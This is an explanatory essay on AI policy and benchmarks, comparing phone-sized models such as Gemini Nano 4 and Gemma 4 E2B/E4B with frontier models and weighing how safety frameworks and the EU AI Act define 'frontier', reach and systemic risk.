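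Each company interprets the scope of its own safety policy. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases, Google decides whether to check a model that isn't at its frontier, and Anthropic decides whether a new model is significantly more capable. All three have a commercial interest in releasing models quickly, so critics worry that they will choose whichever scope is convenient.

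Fortune reported that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report because, in OpenAI's words, it was "not a frontier model". OpenAI may well have been right, since it already had reasoning models that were better at hard problems. But without the report, outsiders lacked the document they would have used to check that claim.

A clear scope doesn't guarantee a safety report either. Fortune (2025) reported that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one while promoting it as its most capable model yet. Critics accused Google of breaking promises it had made to the US government and at an international summit. Google published a model card only after people could use the model.

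Developers' rules can change much faster than laws, which is the main argument for them. New York's RAISE Act takes effect more than a year after the legislature first passed it. Between September 2025 and July 2026, Google published two new versions of its framework and Anthropic published five of its policy. Google could add its lower danger levels without waiting for a legislature.

Speed also makes it easier to weaken a rule just as it starts to matter. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to keeping the risks from its models acceptably low whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

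GovAI, an AI governance research group, is more favourable in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It argues that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow, and it welcomes the new Risk Reports. But it notes that the reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself, and it worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

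OpenAI faced a similar problem with Astra. Its 2025 framework required it to halt development of any model at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards, and it had not yet specified them. In August, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI was revising the framework as Astra approached that level, and that the company's new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical level. A legislature could hardly have acted that fast, but OpenAI was revising the rules for a model it wanted to release.

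The case for fast revision is strongest for tests and safeguards, which depend on new research. It is weaker for the rule on which models a company must report on, because that rule is meant to constrain the company's choices. California's law already partly combines the two approaches. A large frontier developer writes its own framework, but it must follow that framework and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days.

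For models below the compute threshold, however, these promises are still voluntary. Google could remove much of the uncertainty about Nano by running the quick check its framework already allows and publishing a short result with each new version, which would take far less work than another 90-page report.

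## How far behind the best models are those that run on a phone?

Phone-sized models are roughly two to three years behind the best models on tests given to both. They come closest on short science and mathematics questions, and are much further behind on obscure facts and on long tasks that a model must complete by itself.

Google doesn't appear to have published test scores for Gemini Nano 4. The best substitutes are the scores of Gemma 4 E2B and E4B, the open models Google built it on.

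### Scores on the same tests

Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, is among the strongest public models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists its results on more than a dozen tests, but Google has published no scores for E2B or E4B on any of them. The closest to a shared test is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many subjects. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% on it using tools such as web search, which make the test considerably easier.

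Claude Fable 5, an earlier model that led the rankings in June 2026, allows a fairer comparison because the testing company Artificial Analysis gave it the same tests as the small models. The scores below are Artificial Analysis's, as reproduced in Design for Online's *Gemma 4 E4B (Reasoning)* and *Gemma 4 E2B (Reasoning)* (2026) and Dataconomy's *Claude Fable 5 (Adaptive Reasoning, Max Effort, Opus 4.8 Fallback)* (2026).

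| Test | E2B | E4B | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (reasoning about graduate-level science) | 43.3% | 57.6% | 92.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 4.8% | 3.7% | 53.3% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 20.9% | 24.4% | 60.2% |
| Terminal-Bench Hard (agent tasks at a command line) | 3% | 8.3% | 62.9% |
| *Released* | April 2026 | April 2026 | June 2026 |
| *Settings* | Reasoning on | Reasoning on | Maximum effort, with Claude Opus 4.8 as fallback |

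The small models do best on GPQA Diamond, partly because each question has four options, so guessing alone would score about 25%. On Terminal-Bench Hard, where guessing doesn't help, Claude Fable 5 completed more than seven times as many tasks as E4B. E2B scored slightly higher than E4B on Humanity's Last Exam, but the difference is probably noise, since both failed nearly all of it.

Google's own figures for GPQA Diamond are almost the same, at 43.4% and 58.6%. Agent scores vary much more with the choice of tasks. On τ²-bench, in which a model acts as a customer service agent, Google DeepMind reports 57.5% for E4B on the retail tasks, and its model card lists an average of 42.2% over three subjects. Artificial Analysis got 20.8% for E4B, compared with 98.5% for Claude Fable 5.

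Artificial Analysis also combines its tests into a single score, the Intelligence Index. Its *Gemma 4* (2026) gives E4B 19 points and E2B 15. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 64.9. The company has since made the index harder. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 vs Gemma 4 E4B* lists E4B at 9 on a September version. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 53 on a closely related version, according to a company post archived by the newsletter The Code.

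By November, seven months later, E4B's score had fallen to 5 because Artificial Analysis had replaced tests on which a small model could earn points with tests on which it mostly fails. Artificial Analysis' *Gemma 4 E4B* puts the median for open models with 4 to 40 billion parameters at 10. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first on the current version.

### Nano 4 on an actual phone

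Android Authority's *I tested Google's upcoming Gemini Nano 4* (2026) is one of the few tests of Nano 4 itself. In April, the reviewer Robert Triggs ran Google's developer preview on a Pixel 10 Pro XL. He gave Nano 3, Nano 4 Fast and Nano 4 Full the same short tasks, of the kind people might give a phone.

All three models correctly calculated the change from $20 for three items at $4.70 each and the time of a reminder due ten hours before an event. They also wrote decent one-sentence summaries. Asked to solve 3x + 27 = 48, Nano 3 answered x = 8, while both versions of Nano 4 gave the right answer, 7. None of them correctly counted the r's in "strawberry", although Nano 4 Full got it right when Triggs capitalised the R.

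Triggs estimated speed from the number of characters in each answer, assuming four per token. He puts comfortable reading speed at 5 to 10 tokens a second.

| Model | Average tokens per second | Triggs's impression |
|---|---|---|
| Nano 3 | 9.6 | Concise, with more mistakes |
| Nano 4 Fast | 19.1 | More accurate than Nano 3, but wordy |
| Nano 4 Full | 5.3 | Most accurate and concise, but slow |

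Nano 4 Fast was therefore about twice as fast as Nano 3, while Google had advertised "up to" four times as fast. It also regularly wrote 50% more text, so it often took about as long to finish. On some prompts, Nano 4 Full fell to 2 tokens a second.

A handful of prompts can't measure accuracy precisely, and Google may have improved the software before release. Other phones can also be much faster. Google reports about 50 tokens a second for Gemma 4 E2B on Samsung's Galaxy S26 Ultra.

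Speed still affects how much of the benchmark performance a user will see. Google tested E2B and E4B with their reasoning mode on, which the preview didn't yet have. If a hard question needs 2,000 tokens of reasoning, Nano 4 Full would take more than six minutes at the speed Triggs measured, probably longer than most people would wait. At 50 tokens a second, it would take 40 seconds.

### Facts take up space

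A model has to store facts in its parameters. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured roughly how much fits by training models on random data. Random data contains no patterns, so a model can predict it better than chance only by memorising it.

For example, a record of 100 coin flips takes 100 bits. If a trained model's predictions let someone reconstruct the record from 30 more bits, the model must hold the other 70. Morris and colleagues added training data until the total memorised stopped rising, at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

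At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 4 billion parameters could hold 14.4 billion bits, or 1.8 GB. But the number of bits per parameter varies between experiments. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, cites earlier work with invented facts that found about 2 bits, which would give 1 GB. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only about 0.8 bits in very small models trained on random labels, which would give 0.4 GB. At any of these rates, a model with a trillion parameters could hold 250 times as much.

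Quantization further limits how many facts a model can store. The compressed version of E2B has a little under 3 bits of memory for each effective parameter, so those parameters can't hold 3.6 bits of facts each. They also have to store grammar, reasoning and the model's other abilities. The lookup tables that stay in the phone's storage may hold some more facts.

Li cites an estimate that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorise every fact in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. Capacity grows in proportion to size, so a model with 4 billion parameters could hold about 0.4% of Wikidata.

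Li also tested whether newer models store facts more efficiently. He wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity, choosing facts that a model can't work out, such as the year a particular museum was founded. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the share of correct answers rose steadily with the logarithm of model size.

Among 100 models with known release dates, accuracy for a given size rose by about 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Li calculates that accuracy would have risen by about 1.3 points a month if knowledge had become as compressible as other abilities. A phone model from 2028 may therefore reason much better than Nano 4 but know about as many obscure facts, unless it is also bigger.

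This weakness doesn't appear on every knowledge test. On AA-Omniscience, a test by Artificial Analysis, E4B scored −20 and the much larger Gemma 4 31B scored −45. The test deducts points for wrong answers but not for declining to answer, so a model that knows less can score higher by guessing less, which is also useful in a phone assistant.

Searching can make up for some missing knowledge. According to Google's model card, Gemma 4's 26-billion-parameter model scored 8.7% on Humanity's Last Exam without search and 17.2% with it. A phone model could also search, but it would need an internet connection, and working offline is one of the main reasons to run a model on a phone.

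### Reasoning shrinks better than long tasks do

A method for solving equations takes up the same space in a model no matter how many equations the model solves with it. This and E2B's reasoning mode help explain why E2B scores higher than Gemma 3's 27-billion-parameter model on a 2026 mathematics competition (37.5% to 20.8%) but lower on MMLU-Pro (60.0% to 67.6%), which depends more on broad knowledge.

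Distillation also passes on reasoning fairly well. In May 2025, DeepSeek released an 8-billion-parameter model that it had trained on reasoning written by its much larger R1. According to data from Epoch AI, the small model scored 61% on GPQA Diamond. Meta's Llama 3.1 model of the same size, which had no such training, had scored 26% ten months earlier.

Long tasks are harder because mistakes accumulate. Suppose a task has 50 steps, one wrong step ruins the result, and mistakes are independent of each other. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 0.99^50, or 61%, of such tasks. At 95% per step, it finishes only 8%. So a small difference on single questions can become a very large one on agent tasks. Real models can correct their mistakes, but stronger models are probably better at that too, which would widen the gap.

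An agent also has to keep track of everything it has read and done. The memory this requires is less of an obstacle than it used to be because Gemma 4's cache is small. Both small models accept up to 128,000 tokens, but they don't use such long texts well. On a Google test of finding the right one of several similar passages in a text of that length, E4B scored 25.4% and E2B 19.1%, compared with 66.4% for Gemma 4 31B.

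Flagship models can also use more computing power. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 can work on an engineering problem for days and direct more than a thousand copies that handle parts of it. A phone limits each app's use of Nano and slows down when it gets hot, so it can't do anything comparable.

### Measuring the gap in time

Scores on different tests are hard to combine, so researchers often measure the gap by how long ago the best model performed as well as a small one does now. In 2025, Epoch AI found that a single top gaming graphics card could run models that matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. For instance, LG's EXAONE 4.0, with 32 billion parameters, scored 74% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, close to the 75% that OpenAI's o1 scored in December 2024.

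Epoch AI warned that the real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks. The finding also doesn't apply to phones. The card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, has 32 GB of dedicated memory and costs about as much as two expensive phones.

In Epoch AI's 2026 update, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) measured the gap between open and closed models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The update covers open models of any size, many of which need a server. Epoch AI's previous estimate of the lag, from October 2025, was three months.

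For phones, the scores of past flagships allow a rough estimate. This table combines Epoch AI's data on those models with Google's results for E2B and E4B:

| Model | Released | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 | November 2023 | 32% | 50% |
| GPT-4 preview | November 2023 | 42% | No score listed |
| **Gemma 4 E2B** | April 2026 | 43.4% | 60.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 47% | 70% |
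| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 54% | 75% |
| **Gemma 4 E4B** | April 2026 | 58.6% | 69.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (updated) | October 2024 | 60% | 77% |

On science reasoning, E4B nearly matches the best models of October 2024, but on MMLU-Pro it matches only those of February 2024. It came out about 18 to 25 months after those models. E2B is closest to models from the winter of 2023–24, more than two years before its release.

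The best models have kept improving since April. By December 2026, the older flagships that E4B matches were 26 to 33 months old, and those that E2B matches were about three years old. The small models also use a separate reasoning mode to reach the scores those flagships reached without one, so they need more time on a phone.

### The densing law

Researchers at Tsinghua University call the trend toward more ability per parameter the *densing law*. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) measures it as "capability density", the estimated number of parameters a standard reference model would need to perform as well as a given model, divided by the given model's actual number of parameters. A 4-billion-parameter model that performs as well as an 8-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2.

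As *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026) recounts, they estimated the density of 29 open models and fitted a line to the highest values over time:

ln(highest density) = A × time + B

On this fit, the highest density doubles about every 3.3 months, so the number of parameters needed for a given level of performance would fall to about a twelfth in a year.

The law can be checked against GPT-4, which had about 1.8 trillion parameters according to Epoch AI's data, or 450 times as many as a 4-billion-parameter phone model. A 450-fold reduction takes nearly nine doublings of density, or 29 months. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 31% on GPQA Diamond, so a 4-billion-parameter model should have matched it by about November 2025. Tencent's Hunyuan 4B had already scored 61% that August, which suggests that the law, if anything, underestimates progress on this kind of test.

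The size of the gap depends on the test. Hunyuan 4B's GPQA score matches those of the best models of October 2024, but its MMLU-Pro score of 52% is about the same as that of Claude 2.1, from November 2023.

The Tsinghua researchers acknowledge that nobody can yet measure a model's absolute ability, so the densities they calculated are relative and depend on the benchmarks they used. Li accepts that the law holds for reasoning and following instructions, but his results show that it does not hold for factual knowledge.

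### Will small models catch up?

Many people infer from these trends that phones will soon run frontier models. In April 2026 the investor Tunguz wrote that E4B "matches GPT-4o", which had been OpenAI's flagship 23 months earlier. His comparison relies on HumanEval, an old programming test. The claim is also roughly right on two other tests. E4B scores higher than GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond (58.6% to 49%) and lower on MMLU-Pro (69.4% to 74%).

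A phone model that matches an old flagship is still behind the current best models, however. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. If the frontier keeps that pace and phone models stay two years behind, they will remain about 28 points behind. For comparison, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are about 8 points apart, according to Edwards and Emberson.

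The densing law implies a lasting gap, because better methods improve large models as well as small ones. Suppose a flagship model of late 2026 has 2 trillion parameters, though its developer wouldn't usually publish the figure. A phone model with 4 billion parameters would match it after about nine doublings of density, in mid-2029. By then, new flagships would also be denser and probably larger. Doubling the size of the phone model would shorten the wait by only 3.3 months, the time density takes to double.

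Old tests also make the gap look smaller than it is. Once the best models score close to 100%, their further progress barely shows, while small models' scores can keep rising. Developers have also had years to train models on similar questions. VentureBeat reported that Artificial Analysis had dropped MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench and the 2025 version of the mathematics competition AIME from its index. Google later used the first two and a newer AIME to promote Gemma 4. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) also dropped GPQA Diamond, because leading models had nearly reached the maximum score, and added more private tests to make the index harder to game.

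The estimate of two to three years relies on these older tests because they were used to evaluate the 2024 flagships. The lag on agent tasks is probably longer, but it is hard to express in years because hardly anyone in 2024 was testing models on the tasks that now separate the leaders.

Even the older tests are enough to show that E2B and E4B do not meet the Frontier Model Forum's definition, at least on ordinary benchmarks. They would now have to beat models such as GPT-5, which scored 85% on GPQA Diamond and 87% on MMLU-Pro, far above E4B. A phone model would more easily reach a fixed capability threshold like the one in the early draft of California's SB 1047.

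## Can a small model be at the frontier for its size?

A small model can be at the frontier for its size, but Google hasn't published the test scores that would show whether Gemini Nano is. "Frontier" here means the best quality available at each size or price, so a phone model can qualify even if it is years behind the best models overall.

### The Pareto frontier

Engineers and economists call this the *Pareto frontier*. SemiAnalysis' *Pareto frontier* defines it as the set of options for which "no other measured point is better on both compared dimensions". For AI models, the two dimensions are often size and a test score. One model *dominates* another if it is no larger, scores no lower, and is smaller, higher-scoring, or both. The frontier consists of the models that no other model dominates.

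Here is an invented example:

| Invented model | Parameters | Score | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 billion | 40 | Yes |
| B | 4 billion | 52 | Yes |
| C | 30 billion | 50 | No, B dominates it |
| D | 1,000 billion | 90 | Yes |

Model C is more than seven times as large as B and scores 2 points lower. Someone who cares only about size and this score has no reason to use C, and *Pareto Frontier*, a guide to comparing AI models, recommends dropping such models from consideration. Model B scores far lower than D, but it is the best option for anyone who has room for only 4 billion parameters.

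Some real models also dominate others. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis gave Gemma 4 E2B 15 points on its Intelligence Index and Google's older Gemma 3 27B 10 points. E2B is also the smaller model, with 5.1 billion parameters in total.

The smallest model in a comparison is on the frontier unless another model of the same size beats it. Model A would still be on the frontier even if it scored 1.

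### The argument over Chrome's model

In May 2026, people on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, argued about whether Nano is a frontier model. They were discussing That Privacy Guy's *Google Chrome silently installs a 4 GB AI model on your device*, an article about Chrome saving Nano's weights to people's computers without asking. One commenter saw an upside, arguing that the weights were now in effect open and that this made Nano the only open American model at "frontier level".

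A sceptic looked up Google's documentation and concluded that Nano wasn't a frontier model, because frontier models don't run on a phone or in a browser. A defender replied that the sceptic had confused the Pareto frontier with the "pure scale frontier", and added that developers make most small models by distilling their biggest ones, so distillation largely determines where the frontier lies at smaller sizes.

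Both sides got some details wrong. The sceptic wrote that Google had distilled the current Nano from Gemini 2.5 Flash, but Google's *ML Kit's Prompt API*, which they linked to, mentions only that nano-v3 has the same architecture as Gemma 3n. Google had also released Gemma 4 under an open licence a month earlier, so Nano wasn't the only open American model with a claim to be at the frontier for its size. "Pure scale" is a poor name for the other sense of "frontier", because most policy definitions depend on what a model can do, with scale at most a proxy.

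### The case for calling Nano a frontier model

Calling a model "frontier for its size" follows a well-established use of the word in engineering, and it suits the decision phone makers face. A company with 2 or 3 GB of phone memory to spare needs to know which of the models that fit is best. It gains little from learning that Claude Fable 5.2 scores higher, because it can't put Fable on a phone.

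Work on small models also produces abilities that no model of that size had before. Artificial Analysis scored Gemma 3n E4B at 6 and Gemma 4 E4B at 19 on the same version of its index. Both have about 8 billion parameters in total. Part of the gain comes from the newer model's reasoning mode, but it is still a much better model of about the same size, and an engineer would naturally call that moving the frontier.

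In its 2023 report on the first Gemini models, as quoted in *Gemini 1.0*, Google called the Nano series "the best-in-class small language models" for tasks such as summarising. That claim ranks Nano against other small models, not large ones.

### How companies use the word

Companies call small or cheap models "frontier" in several senses, sometimes in the same announcement. In December 2025, Google's *Gemini 3 Flash* described the model as "rivaling larger frontier models", which is a claim about being near the best overall. It also described Flash as "pushing the Pareto frontier of quality vs. cost and speed", a claim about the model's quality relative to its cost and speed.

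Gemini 3 Flash suggests that a cheaper model can be at the frontier in both senses. *Build with Gemini 3 Flash, frontier intelligence that scales with you* (Kilpatrick, 2025) reports that it scored 90.4% on GPQA Diamond and 33.7% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools, and that it cost less than a quarter as much as Gemini 3 Pro. But Flash runs in data centres, and E4B scores far lower on both tests.

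Anthropic was more careful when it released its small model Claude Haiku 4.5 in October 2025, describing it as close to the best models but not among them. *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5* opens with the claim that "what was recently at the frontier is now cheaper and faster". Haiku was about as good at coding as Claude Sonnet 4, a leading model from five months earlier, at a third of the cost and more than twice the speed. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Offers Claude Haiku 4.5, a Smaller, Faster, and Cheaper AI Model* reports that the company also promised "near-frontier performance".

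In April 2026, Google DeepMind used "frontier" in the Pareto sense when it promised "frontier-level performance at each size" for Gemma 4. Google's launch post used the word more loosely. It offered "frontier-class reasoning wherever you need it" across the whole family, but its heading "Frontier intelligence, offline" covers only the models with 26 and 31 billion parameters. Google described the phone-sized E2B and E4B, on which it based Nano 4, more cautiously, as bringing "a new level of intelligence for mobile and IoT devices".

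### Is Nano the best model of its size?

Testing the claim would require scores for Nano and its rivals on the same tasks, but Google has mostly published speeds. Chang and colleagues report that nano-v3 processes input at 940 tokens a second on a Pixel 10 Pro, compared with 610 for nano-v2 on the same phone. They also describe how Google checks quality in each supported language, using human raters, AI raters and statistical measures, but they give no results. Android Authority's hands-on trial compared Nano 4 only with Nano 3. No public test appears to compare it with the models that Apple and Microsoft build into their devices.

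General tests might also underrate Nano on the tasks it is used for. For features such as summarising, Google can train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that it adds to the base model for one task. A phone maker choosing a model to proofread messages should compare how well the models proofread, because their scores on a science exam would be of little use.

The scores of related Gemma models suggest that Chrome's model may already have been behind the frontier for its size when people were arguing about it. Commenters believed it was based on Gemma 3n. If it performed like Gemma 3n E4B, then E2B was both smaller (5.1 billion parameters to 8 billion) and higher-scoring (15 points to 6). The defender would then have been wrong to call Chrome's model frontier, though right about what the word means. The comparison slightly favors E2B, because users would have to wait for its reasoning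 mode to get the full benefit.

Nano 4 has a better claim, but it isn't secure either. Tencent's older Hunyuan 4B has half as many total parameters as E4B and scored about 2 points higher on GPQA Diamond, so it dominates E4B on that test. Different testers produced the scores, though, and a gap that small may not be real. E4B is far ahead on MMLU-Pro, so neither model dominates the other across both tests.

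Gemma 4's larger models are another reason for doubt. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B scored 42 on the April version of the index, while the larger Gemma 4 31B scored 39. Artificial Analysis attributes the difference mainly to Gemma's weaker results on agent tasks. Alibaba also makes Qwen3.5 models small enough for phones, and they seem likely to have the same advantage. If so, they would beat E2B and E4B on that index.

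But Gemma 4 31B used 39 million output tokens to complete the tests, while Qwen3.5 27B used 98 million, so Qwen no longer dominates Gemma on a graph of score against tokens. A developer can often find a pair of measures that puts its model on the frontier, so a claim to be on the frontier means little unless the developer names the measures.

### What counts as size?

"Size" can mean several things, including a model's total parameters and the parameters it uses per token. These differ in models that are divided into many parts, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. Gemma 4 26B A4B has 25.2 billion parameters but uses 3.8 billion per token. That is slightly fewer than E4B's 4.5 billion effective parameters, yet 26B A4B scores higher on every test for which Google DeepMind reports results for both models. If size means parameters used per token, then E4B is not at the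 frontier for its size.

A phone still has to store all 25.2 billion parameters. At 4 bits each, they take up 12.6 GB, more than the total memory of a 12 GB phone. Memory is the right measure of size for this purpose, and E4B needs much less of it.

Inkling 2 Mini, which the US company Thinking Machines released in November 2026, is a more extreme case. It runs its middle 12 layers three times for each token, reusing the same weights. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists 26.4 billion total parameters, with 3.4 billion different ones active per token, or 5.4 billion counting repeated uses. Artificial Analysis put it on the Pareto frontier for active parameters, with a score of 20 on an index where E4B now scores 5. It wouldn't fit on most phones either.

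Models can also be compared by cost instead of size. Willison, in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731*, describes an Artificial Analysis chart that plots scores against cost per task, with a dotted "Pareto line". DeepSeek's model is at the cheap end, with a score of 50 for about 3 cents a task, although it has 304 billion parameters. App developers pay nothing for server time when they use Nano, and a cost of zero can't be plotted on the chart's logarithmic scale. Nano is hard to beat on price alone, though running it drains the user's battery.

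The choice of models to compare against also matters. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) wrote of another model, Inkling Small, that "no open weights model at its size or smaller scores higher". This is a good way to phrase the claim because it specifies the competitors and anyone can check it against published scores. Google could make a similar claim about Nano 4, with supporting figures. For now, the evidence suggests that Nano 4 is a good model for its size, but calling it the best would be a guess.

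### Why regulators need the other sense

A regulator can't use the Pareto frontier to find models with new or dangerous abilities, because every size has a best model. Google has released a version of Gemma 3 with only 270 million parameters. Even if it were the best model of that size, that would not be a reason to test whether it could help someone make biological weapons.

The Pareto frontier also includes more models as people add measures. If 100 models have unrelated scores on two measures, about 5 of them on average will be on the frontier by chance. With three measures, the number rises to about 14. Developers can also compare models on speed, price, battery use and dozens of tests, so a great many models can claim to be on the frontier.

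Worse, the Pareto frontier can leave out a model that regulators want to examine. Suppose the invented example also had a model E, with 1,100 billion parameters and a score of 89. D is smaller and scores 1 point higher, so E is off the frontier. But E is the second most capable model in the world, and if D can do something dangerous, E very probably can too, even though it is less efficient. Model A, with a score of 40, stays on the frontier although larger models can already do better.

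The two sides on Hacker News were therefore using "frontier" for two different properties. The sceptic meant how capable a model is compared with all others, which helps determine which models need testing for severe risks. The defender meant how capable a model is for its size, which helps people choose one for a particular device and shows how quickly efficiency is improving. The second property also helps regulators predict when an ability that now needs a data centre will fit on a phone.

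## Should it matter where a model runs and how many people have it?

Where a model runs and how many people have it should affect which rules apply to it, but neither is a good reason to treat a weak model as a frontier model. Wide use exposes more people to a model's ordinary errors and biases, and running on people's devices limits what the developer can see or undo. For Gemini Nano, privacy, consumer and product law deal with most of these problems better than frontier rules would.

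### How far Nano has spread

Nano was available on over 140 million devices in April 2026, according to the Android Developers Blog, and Google doesn't appear to have published a newer figure. Those devices had older versions, since Nano 4 wasn't out yet. The figure doesn't measure how many people use Nano.

Chrome has probably added many more. Alexander Hanff, a computer scientist and lawyer who writes as That Privacy Guy, reported in May 2026 that the browser was saving a 4 GB file of Nano's weights to people's computers without asking. He found the file in a new Chrome profile he had set up for an automated privacy audit, in which software opened web pages and nobody touched the keyboard or mouse. According to the Mac's log of file changes, Chrome installed the file in about 14 and a half minutes. Hanff also cited reports from Windows users that Chrome downloaded the file again whenever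 they deleted it.

Engadget's *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges* partly confirmed this. The reporter found the file on one Mac, deleted it and saw it return several minutes later. But a second Mac and a colleague's laptop didn't have it, so not every Chrome user has the file.

Nobody outside Google knows how many computers received the file. Hanff calculated the climate impact of the download for 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion devices, but he chose those numbers as illustrations, not as estimates of how many devices have Nano.

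Google told Engadget that it had offered Nano in Chrome since 2024, and that the model powers features such as scam detection "without sending your data to the cloud". Chrome removes the model if the device runs low on resources. In February, Google had begun rolling out a setting that deletes the model and stops further downloads. Hanff seems to have overlooked this setting, but Android Authority's *How to remove Gemini Nano from Chrome* (2026) found that many users still didn't have it in May. *Google quietly rewrote Chrome's AI documentation* (Mehrotra, 2026) reports that Google later updated its help page to explain that Chrome needs about 20 GB of free disk space to install the model. The model itself still takes up about 4 GB.

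Chrome's most visible AI feature is "AI Mode", a button in the address bar. Quartz explains that Chrome sends anything people type into it to Google's servers, rather than processing it with Nano. Nano handles less prominent features, such as help with writing and organising tabs. Someone could therefore have Nano installed and use AI in Chrome every day without ever using the model.

### Can reach alone bring a model under the EU's strictest rules?

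Most frontier rules ignore how many people use a model. The EU's AI Act is the main exception, because reach is one of the things the European Commission weighs when it decides whether to designate a model below the compute threshold. Two of the seven criteria in Annex XIII of the EU AI Act concern it:

- Criterion (f) is "whether it has a high impact on the internal market due to its reach". The Commission must presume this if the developer has made the model available to "at least 10 000 registered business users established in the Union".
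- Criterion (g) is "the number of registered end-users".

Google could easily reach ten thousand businesses, but doing so would settle only criterion (f). The Commission would still have to weigh the other six.

It is also unclear how to count Nano's users, since nobody has to register with Google to use a model that comes with a phone. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, defines reach as the number of people who directly interact with a model and proposes that larger providers report monthly user numbers. On that definition, a copy of Nano that nobody uses adds nothing to its reach. To count users, Google would need phones and browsers to report when people use Nano, because the requests don't pass through its servers.

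Whether reach alone could be enough is a harder question, but one can reasonably argue that it could. The EU AI Act's *Article 51* lets the Commission designate a model with "capabilities or an impact equivalent to" those of a model with high-impact capabilities. The words "or an impact" would add little if the model always needed the capabilities too. The Act's explanatory text is clearer, since the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* says that a model should count if it has high-impact capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". The European Commission has also written that some models below the state of the art may pose systemic risks, for example through reach.

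The argument against counting reach relies on the Act's definition of systemic risk, which is a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Reach appears later in the definition, as one way such a risk can significantly affect the EU market. A popular but weak model has no high-impact capabilities, so strictly speaking it can't pose a risk specific to them.

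*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025), a legal analysis, settles on this narrower reading after considering a looser one, under which the risk could come from any ability the most advanced models have, including ordinary text generation. The paper favors a more open rule, arguing that less advanced models can cause systemic harm too. But it concludes that under the current Act, the risk must be significantly greater in the most advanced models than in weaker ones.

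The narrower reading seems stronger. A recital helps courts interpret a law but can't override its articles, and Recital 111 begins with the statement that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities". The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but didn't settle the matter, since the consolidated text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* marks no changes to that article.

Reach could still decide the outcome for a model close to the frontier. Nano isn't close, since its training used about a fortieth of the compute threshold and its base models are years behind on benchmarks. If the Commission designated it for its reach alone, Google would have a good chance of overturning the decision in court.

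A future version of Nano might be easier to designate for its capabilities. The AI Act Service Desk notes that a model's autonomy or tool use can be decisive, and Nano can already call an app's tools over several steps.

Designation might not help much with the harms of wide use, either. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show compliance, specifies four systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Google could end up spending most of its effort testing whether Gemini Nano, a model used for proofreading, can help people make weapons. Discrimination and false information aren't on the list, although the code requires developers to consider whether their models pose other systemic risks.

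Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, does use reach alone. It puts its strictest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, which must assess risks such as the spread of illegal content and effects on elections. User numbers make sense as the main test there because a platform does harm largely by spreading content to many people. Nano isn't a platform or a search engine, and it mostly works on one person's text at a time.

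### What running locally changes

A developer has the most control over a model on its own servers and the least over one that anyone can download. Nano falls between the two, since Google's software normally runs it but the weights are on the user's device.

| | Cloud model | Gemini Nano | Freely downloadable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the developer see misuse? | Yes, if it monitors requests | Not normally | No |
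| Can it cut off a user? | Yes | Only within its own software | No |
| Can it replace a faulty version? | Yes, for everyone at once | On connected devices, but not in copied files | It can only offer a new version |
| Does the user's text stay on the device? | No | Yes, for requests Nano handles | Yes, if the user runs it locally |
| What limits heavy use? | Price and the developer's limits | The device, battery and app quotas | The user's hardware |

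If someone repeatedly asks a cloud model for help with fraud, the developer can notice the pattern, close the account and improve its filters for everyone else. With a local model, the developer has to put the safeguards on the device in advance. Hanff found that Chrome had installed smaller models alongside Nano, including some that check text for safety. But a determined user could copy Nano's weights and run them without those checks.

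The automatic downloads that annoyed Chrome users also let Google replace a faulty model on most computers without waiting for their owners to act. Google can't replace a model on a device that stays offline, or a copy that someone has moved elsewhere.

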